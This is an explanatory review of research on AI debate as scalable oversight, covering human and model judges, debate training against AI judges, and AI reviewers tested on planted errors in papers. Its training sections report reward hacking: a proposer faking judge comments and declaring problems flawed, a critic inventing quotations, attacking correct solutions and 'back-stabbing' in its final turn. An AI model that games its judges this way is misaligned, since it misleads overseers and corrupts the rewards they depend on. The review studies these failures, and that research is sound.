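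It is less certain whether debate beat consultancy. For human judges, Carro and colleagues report a before-and-after test within each group but no test comparing the two groups. A significant gain in one group and no significant change in another don't establish that the groups differ. Comparing the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.75% gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives about 0.03, but that comparison favours debate because the debate group started with low accuracy. With all three debate groups combined, both comparisons give about 0.1.

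The main limitation is that the consultancy group had only 80 people. The format also differed between the groups, because people questioned the adviser live but read a finished transcript of the debate. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence that debate outperforms an adviser with an assigned side, because it had 448 sessions of each kind and live questioning in both.

An accuracy of 57.6% is also low. Only 53 of 92 people were right, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The combined 58.6% is clearly better than guessing, but about four in ten verdicts were still wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, got about 85% of the same questions right before reading any arguments. Participants would have done far better by asking it and accepting its answer. Debate is meant for judges who can't safely do that because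 they fear the model is lying, but 58.6% accuracy would be a poor basis for their decisions too.

People who started with the wrong view of the whole topic remained more often wrong than right. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44% in the group that judged alone, while the accuracy of people who started with the right view rose from 62% to 70%. Those who started with the wrong view had more room to improve, and neither change was statistically significant by itself.

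Carro and colleagues also had some people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, which the researchers took as a sign that the benefit of debate carried over. The evidence for this is thin, because the result was not significantly above chance and the uncertainty range for its difference from ordinary debate runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

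People's judgements were more accurate when they were more confident. Keeping only the judgements in which people were at least 75% confident after the debate raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85% brought accuracy to 75% but left only 28% of the judgements. A journal could use such a rule to decide which papers need a specialist, but only if it could afford specialists for most of them.

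### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The participants had answered individually, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

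This is about what one would expect if the judges made independent errors, since the majority of three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would then be right about 63% of the time. Confidence weighting added two correct groups out of 72, too few to establish that it helps. The rise of almost 20 points also exaggerates the effect of the debates, because majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, and the groups started below 50% and ended above it.

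Judges' errors may not be independent, however, and majority voting doesn't remove a bias that most judges share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a preregistered study that Brown University researchers released in October 2026, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. The style of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

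Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one of Carro and colleagues' groups, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both groups. If a panel becomes more confident in its verdict after discussing a paper, an editor should therefore not assume that the verdict has become more reliable.

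### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight AI models. Because the facts were probably in their training data, most of the models already knew many of the answers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
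| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40% | 62.80% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30% | 47.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20% | 58.60% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). Sonnet also got worse after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, and that fall was significant. When a judge already knows most of the answers, skilled arguments can mislead it on more questions than they can correct.

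The three small open models had a cruder problem, favouring whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second, and for Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Showing each debate in both orders reveals this bias but doesn't improve the judge. A developer who used such a model to reward debaters would mostly reward them for going first.

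Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large. Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5, and the small models too far below it. But the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, because people improved even though they are presumably also far below Opus 4.5 on these topics. Unlike the models, people started with little knowledge of the answers, so they had more to learn from the debates.

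To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false view of each topic. Debate often moved the models further towards their assigned view. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when that view was true and fell from 17% to 6% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, improving from 4% to 20% when assigned a false view. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false view may have been following the first instruction. The human judges reported beliefs they actually held, so their results are not directly comparable with the models' results.

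AI judges with these assigned views tended to defer to the majority on their panel. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges gave up correct views more often than incorrect ones (26% compared with 18%), although this difference could be due to chance.

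Forcing a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, and about 4% of panels did. This could account for most of the fall, which may therefore reflect little about the quality of the discussion.

Increasing a panel from three copies of the same model to seven didn't improve accuracy either, and discussion lowered the seven Sonnet judges' accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. But when the seven judges were drawn from five models and given different demographic personas, discussion raised accuracy significantly, from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these mixed panels, judges who held the minority view were also more likely to give up a wrong answer (28%) than a right one (11%).

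The mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also didn't test whether a mixed panel would do just as well by voting without discussion, which would take less computation. Accuracy in the mixed panels of seven had fallen from 61.3% to 58.3% during the debates, so about half of the gain from their later discussion only made up for that loss.

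## Debate before weaker AI judges, and debate as training

Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts, one from each participant, but training a model on debates takes far more. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran 512 debates in each training step and estimated the cost at about $2.50 per step, or $250 for 100 steps. People can't judge at that speed or price, so researchers use an AI model as the judge.

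Researchers usually choose a judge weaker than the debaters, to imitate people supervising a system that knows more than they do. Developers might also work this way in practice, using last year's model to judge next year's. But the judge is an imperfect stand-in for a person. It often comes from the same company as the debaters and was trained on similar data, so it may share blind spots with them that a person wouldn't have.

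Most of these experiments use mathematics, code and logic puzzles, because a program can check answers against a key or with tests. Researchers use the key to count how often the judge was right, but the judge never sees it. The tasks are somewhat artificial, because anyone with an answer key doesn't need a debate to find the answer.

### Small gains in 2024

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test at Google DeepMind, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models of different strengths judged. Judges were more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy on every type of task, although assigned consultancy is a weak baseline.

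The judge answering alone was a harder baseline for debate to beat. When only the debaters could read the source text, most judges did better with debate than alone, though giving the judge the text worked better still. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

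The researchers also looked at cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text-only questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. A judge that heard only this model tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers. On those text-only questions, the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, and weaker judges were less accurate than when they heard the model alone. Nobody had trained these models to debate or to judge debates, so Kenton and colleagues considered the results weakly promising.

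### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used the proposer-and-critic form. The proposer writes its own answer. The critic then works through that answer and says whether it agrees, showing its reasoning to both the proposer and the judge. After rebuttals, the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

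The paper measures judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge that approves every answer. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of answers given that verdict that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that receive it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

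In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added three sets of competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when it saw the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence (consultancy), the answer with one critique, or a full debate.

| Task | Debaters → judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
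| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
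| Maths | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The first five rows are the pairings from May. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of them and made no clear difference on the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The original instruction to distrust the proposer made the judge reject too many sound answers when it saw only one side. A fairer range for the three pairings where debate helped is therefore 7 to 16 points.

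Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. On the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers after debate than after consultancy. They rejected about the same share of right answers in both settings. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

On mathematics, debate raised the larger Qwen pair's score by about 5 points compared with showing the judge the answer alone, left gpt-oss's unchanged and lowered the smaller Qwen pair's by 5 points. Elasky and colleagues count both the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss as successes because debate beat consultancy. That comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because hearing the proposer defend its answer in consultancy made all three judges do worse than seeing the answer alone.

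### The critic-judge gap

The May paper proposes two conditions to explain why debate helped some pairings and not others. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper measures this gap as the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the answer. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the gap was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair, so these critics had little or no advantage over the judge. All the debating models were better at checking answers than at producing them, and this more obvious measure didn't predict where debate would help.

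A second experiment supports this explanation. On code, the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that had written the debates. Consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate's barely changed, at 0.837, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3. With the simplified instructions, the advantage was 2 points, which could be chance. In effect, the critique had given the smaller judge most of what a larger judge would have known. Someone who trusts the larger model could therefore get most of the benefit by making it the judge, so the critique is more useful to someone who trusts only the smaller model.

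The second condition is that the judge must check the criticism instead of summarising it. Reviewers read samples of the transcripts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairings, the judge had done so in 91% to 100% of the debates, with or without rebuttals. Adding a critic seems to have made the gpt-oss judge check less often. It worked something out for itself in 82% of consultancies, but in only 31% of full debates and 16% of cases where it saw a single critique.

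The June update makes this second condition harder to accept. On mathematics and code, the larger Qwen judge recognised 87.5% of the relevant cases when the critic was right and only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, even in a pairing that the May paper classed as verifying. A judge can write out its own calculation and still adopt the critic's conclusion. Both conditions failed on the same two of the five pairings, so we can't tell from these results whether the second matters separately.

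One reader of the update pointed out that the judge and critic always came from the same model family. They might understand each other unusually well, or miss the same errors. The researchers thought the second was more likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

### Rebuttals and the objection that this isn't debate

Full debates did no better than a single critique on the successful pairings, and the judge gave the same verdict either way in 94% to 99% of cases. For a one-off judgement, it is therefore enough to produce an answer, have another model criticise it once, and show both to the judge. Adding a second independent adviser doesn't replace the critique. On the code tasks, having two advisers instead of one improved the larger Qwen judge by a statistically insignificant 2 points and made the smaller one 6 points worse.

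This doesn't fit well with the theory of debate, in which later rounds matter most because they narrow a dispute to something small enough to check. The likely reason is that these disputes didn't need narrowing. A critic can refute a program by giving one input on which it fails, and the judge can try to trace that input immediately.

In the forum discussion, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was not adversarial debate and that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The critic may agree with the proposer, and neither is trying to win. The researchers agreed that their debates were collaborative. They had let the critic choose its position to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they hoped to train models on this version and the fully competitive one. In their planned version, one side gains and the other loses when they disagree.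 Neither gains when they agree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer. To apply that last rule to an open question, the judge has to notice that both models are wrong, and it gets the least help when they agree.

Given this objection, the experiment shows that a second opinion can help a weak grader, which is useful to an editor, but it doesn't test whether a model that argues for a falsehood will lose to an opponent that benefits from exposing it.

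The same reader suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because it rewards a judge for a balanced mix of verdicts, even random ones. The researchers calculated that this could explain about 1 of the 14 points on code. They also published plain accuracy, where debate beat consultancy by 11 points on both logic pairings, 8 on code for the larger Qwen pair, and 1.5 to 5 on mathematics.

### Training against a judge that never changes

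In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. When an AI judge gives the reward, the model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters against copies of themselves on reading questions whose source text the judge couldn't see.

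In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported a larger experiment at Google DeepMind on difficult competition-style mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice and Bob:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons privately and writes out a solution.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
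3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads everything and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
5. The training program adjusts the model in both roles and leaves the judge unchanged.

In the baseline there was no Bob. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, to show roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. On problems held back from training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. The researchers express debate's gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and true answers:

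(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% reflects a difference of only 2 points, and it is uncertain because it rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and a single run with true answers. If that single run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would have been 37% or 57%. The researchers also warn that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

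The results after the peak matter more. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. A developer would need an answer key to stop the baseline run at its best point, and without one would see only the rising reward and keep going.

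The transcripts show how the baseline went wrong. Alice began adding fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't start impersonating anyone, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes blamed the problem.

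Two single-player remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her accuracy.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob's reward depends only on whether the judge rejects Alice's answer, so he gets the same reward for discrediting a correct solution as for exposing a wrong one. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. The judge tended to accept longer critiques, and writing more was easier than finding a real error. Human participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also easier to persuade when they received more claims.

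Once Bob always wins, training also stops working for Alice. Her reward is close to zero whether her solution is right or wrong, so the training program can no longer use it to determine which solutions to encourage.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. But a limit may not leave Bob room to explain a subtle error. "The authors assigned 68 patients and analysed 60" fits easily, but an objection to a complicated statistical model might not. At 150 words, Bob had already started using bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

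Instructions had little lasting effect. One version told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded and behaved as he did when told to attack. He pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. For Alice, the effect was beneficial. When the researchers instructed her to give wrong answers, training taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy reached a similar peak. They call this a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has only been told to.

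They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. Debate still did better than the baseline, and letting Alice answer Bob's critique helped further, although the rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge. During the debates, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice replied in capital letters. Rebuttals may therefore help when the judge is too weak to check a critique alone, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' one-off judgements.

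In a final test, the researchers trained Bob as a judge on true answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. This suggests that Bob could often find the truth, but the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for him to convince it.

### When the judge gets worse and the answers get better

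Wells and colleagues used a similar game with the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. As the researchers had hoped, the proposer's accuracy rose more than in consultancy but less than with true answers. But in the longer version of the game, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

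The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply, a tactic the researchers call a back-stab. They blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always has the last word. A stronger judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend.

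A worsening judge can still train a better proposer, because the training program compares several solutions to the same problem and needs only a difference in reward between the better and worse ones. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, its verdict is correct only 42.5% of the time, yet right answers still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. A proposer could learn from this judge, but a journal that followed its verdicts would reject four in five sound papers. Success in training therefore doesn't mean the verdicts are reliable enough for scientific oversight.

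The published curves come from a single random seed. The researchers also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy, and they caution against reading much into the comparison.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and so had less mathematics left to learn, which may explain why exploitation grew here and not in DeepMind's main experiment. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning. The word limits probably mattered too. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in DeepMind's experiment. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether such fixes would last or new tricks would replace the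 old ones.

### Does the critic have to compete?

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues simulated training without changing any model. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They then calculated what would happen if each side always used whichever of its *N* attempts did best with the judge. A larger *N* represents more training.

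The study used 28 questions covering code, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters. On code without a critic, picking the solutions the judge rated highest raised its approval rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic offset this on code and Lean. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on code and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean. Picking the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. According to a follow-up analysis in the discussion, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over several of them.

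If an ordinary critic does as well as one that is trying to win, then competition, which is central to the case for debate, adds little. DeepMind's early experiments suggest that competition does matter, because debate with a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than the baseline. Both results may hold, because training can gradually build up a trick that the model would almost never try on its own, whereas picking among existing attempts can't produce one. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough under selection, which applies milder pressure, but fail under training. Arcadia Alignment also says its results don't settle whether improving the critic helps.

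One published example shows how little it may take to persuade a judge. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a network of two points joined to a centre, the formula gives 6. One critique also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. A more effective critique gave 4 and called the formula wrong, which lowered the chance to zero. The right value is 5: one step from the centre to the first point, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the second. The judge was right to reject the program, but it was persuaded by an incorrect calculation.

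### What open scientific questions would require

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. For debate to help with a question such as whether a drug works, the critic would have to be better than the judge at assessing that kind of claim. Testing whether it is also requires known answers. A developer could use questions that scientists have since settled, but the models may have memorized the answers, as most of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment seemed to have done. Even if the critic did better than the judge on settled questions, it might not do better on new ones.

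The judge would also need some way to check the criticism. It can trace a program on a suggested input, but it can't run a similar test on the objection that a trial's dropouts were probably sicker than the other patients. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be much harder for a judge to recognise when no calculation can show who is right.

The judge would have to assess the reasoning as well as the conclusion. DeepMind's judge decided only whether the final answer was correct. In early mathematics trials for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one critic accepted a claim without checking it, although the whole solution depended on it, and the final number happened to be right. In science this would be a serious failure, because a drug may work even though the trial doesn't show it.

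Mistakes in the answer key can also make debate look worse than it is, or reward the wrong behaviour. In an earlier experiment by the same group on a popular set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the answers that the tests marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests, and a later review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. An answer key based on published findings is unlikely to have fewer errors.

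Finally, the judge's weaknesses would have to be harder to learn than the science. DeepMind's results suggest that in mathematics they are easier to learn. Skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them, probably because the same trick works on many problems that each need different mathematics. If the judge is easy to fool on a few scientific claims, a model could therefore learn a habit from those claims and apply it to all the others.

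## Critics and reviewers tested on planted errors

In DeepMind's debates, Bob's reward depended on turning the judge against Alice's answer. An adversarial reviewer is a model instructed to find faults in a finished piece of work. It has less incentive than Bob to exaggerate, unless a developer trains it on the judge's verdicts. But no opponent answers it, so the judge has to notice when it exaggerates or reports a fault that isn't there.

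It also does less than a referee, who judges whether a paper is new and important as well as sound. The narrower task is easier to test, because experimenters can plant an error and count who finds it, while there is no answer key for importance. Models also seem to do the narrower task better. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 papers. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked to look for errors.

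Researchers first trained models to write such critiques of shorter texts. At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues trained one to criticise code in 2024. Both teams wanted to help people grade a model's work.

### How to plant an error

Suppose the invented trial had been sound, and the investigators had analysed all 68 patients assigned to the drug. An experimenter could edit the paper so that the analysis covers only the 60 who finished, give it to several models and count how many mention the missing 8.

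What this measures depends on small details of the edit. If the experimenter changes 68 to 60 everywhere, no reader could find the error, so a model that misses it has done nothing wrong. Alharbi (2026) complains in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* that studies of this kind rarely establish that anyone could detect their planted errors. But if the experimenter forgets the abstract, which still gives a relapse rate for 68 patients, a model can catch the mismatch by comparing two numbers. It would get credit without knowing why dropouts matter, and might miss the same error in a real paper that left them out consistently.

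Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers, left the contradicting evidence elsewhere in each paper, and checked that a reviewer could detect every error. This makes the test fair, but it also means most of the errors are contradictions, so the test mainly measures whether a model cross-checks one part of a paper against another.

A reviewer may also spot a planted error from clues that a real error would not give. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a model plant 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 papers from AI conferences. People who read 50 of the altered passages rated 34% as not flowing from one sentence to the next and 8% as obviously written by AI. A reviewer might notice the awkward join and look harder at that paragraph. A system with web access could also find the original paper and compare the two versions.

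These tests can also make reviewers look worse than they are, because a model scores zero if it reports a serious error that was already in the original paper but misses the planted one. Xi and colleagues tried to limit this by using papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025.

The planted errors also differ in how much they matter. Teo and colleagues first had a model alter random sentences, and the changes sometimes contradicted a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor detail of the implementation. They then had a model map how each paper's claims and evidence depend on one another, and graded each contradiction by its distance from a main claim. Review systems found more of the contradictions close to a main claim, which matter more to an editor, than of the distant ones.

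### Fifteen models and 607 human reviewers

In a study published in 2008, researchers planted methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random, in reports of clinical trials and had 607 reviewers assess them without knowing about the errors. In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that extends the study to 15 large language models. GeekWeek reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers had found 27%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. None of the models had special training in reviewing medical papers. Their average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

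The 2008 manuscripts might have been in the models' training data. To check this, the team planted the same 14 types of error in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access. Opus 5.5 found 99% of these errors, so memory is a poor explanation for its success.

Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, adds that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored every review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden. Anthropic makes both of these models and the winning model, Opus 5.5. This could have helped Opus 5.5 a little, but a fixed key leaves limited room for favouritism, and an OpenAI model did almost as well.

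There is more reason to doubt the human figure. Nobody asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, so, as Rust's team acknowledges, some may have stopped once they found a good enough reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the researchers behind FLAWS, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a model won't stop looking. The models also have the benefit of today's guidelines for running trials, some of which were not in general use in 2008.

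Shah's objection matters because an editor needs the right recommendation more than a complete list of errors. If a paper has nine errors and a referee reports only the faulty randomisation and recommends rejection, the referee's detection rate is 11%, but the recommendation is correct.

Even so, early stopping can't explain the whole gap. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine significant errors in trial reports. Reviewers found three on average, so many must have kept looking after they found the first. Nearly a quarter found one or none, and those who found none had no reason to stop early. Xi and colleagues also cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers.

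The comparison also uses only one referee per model, but journals usually ask several. If each referee finds 27% of the errors independently, three together find about 61%, since the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.73³, or 39%. The true figure would be lower, because an error that is hard for one referee to find is usually hard for the others. A fairer test would ask today's referees to list every fault and compare the whole panel with the model.

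Rust says he won't review another paper without AI, and he considers it increasingly dangerous and unethical to leave the assessment of medical research to people alone. The experiment supports his decision to use AI better than it supports his claim about danger and ethics. It shows that models find errors that referees miss, but it didn't test whether editors make better decisions when they have the models' lists of errors.

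### Lower rates on other papers

Other results are much more mixed. Xi and colleagues planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining a key claim, and the best of five models from 2025 found 39.1%. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve systems, the worst of which found almost none. Alharbi's two models found 12.1% of his 145 errors. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, built a small model that investigates a paper step by step, and it found 27% of the logical errors in a set by Dycke and Gurevych. By contrast, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that one model found 99% of the errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies.

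| Test | Papers | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's team | Clinical trials | 53% to 99%, across 15 models |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Policy evaluations | 99%, best model, one error per paper |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics and machine learning | About 2% to 81%, across twelve systems |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 20% to 39%, with ten guesses |
| Fang and colleagues | Set by Dycke and Gurevych | 27%, compared with 21% for the best rival |
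| Alharbi | Machine learning | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to cross-check |

The rates in this table depend on which models the researchers tested, what kinds of error they planted and what they counted as a hit, so no single rate shows how well AI can find errors in papers.

### Newer models find more

The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors in the economics papers. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimate that the lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

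Tests on trial reports show a similar change. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (November 2025) tested models against CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials. It concluded that they recognised well-reported items but couldn't reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. Within a year, every model that Rust's team tested found more than half of the planted flaws. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the earlier conclusion now looks doubtful.

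The same caution applies to Alharbi's low rates. He tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open models well behind those at the top of the table. He concluded that current language models are unsuitable as screeners, but his evidence supports that conclusion only for these two models.

Models' memory of known bugs can exaggerate their progress, though, as a test on software shows. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave nine models the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, which were real rather than planted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But when asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs unknown to every model,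 Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, which is still an improvement but a smaller one than the full results suggest.

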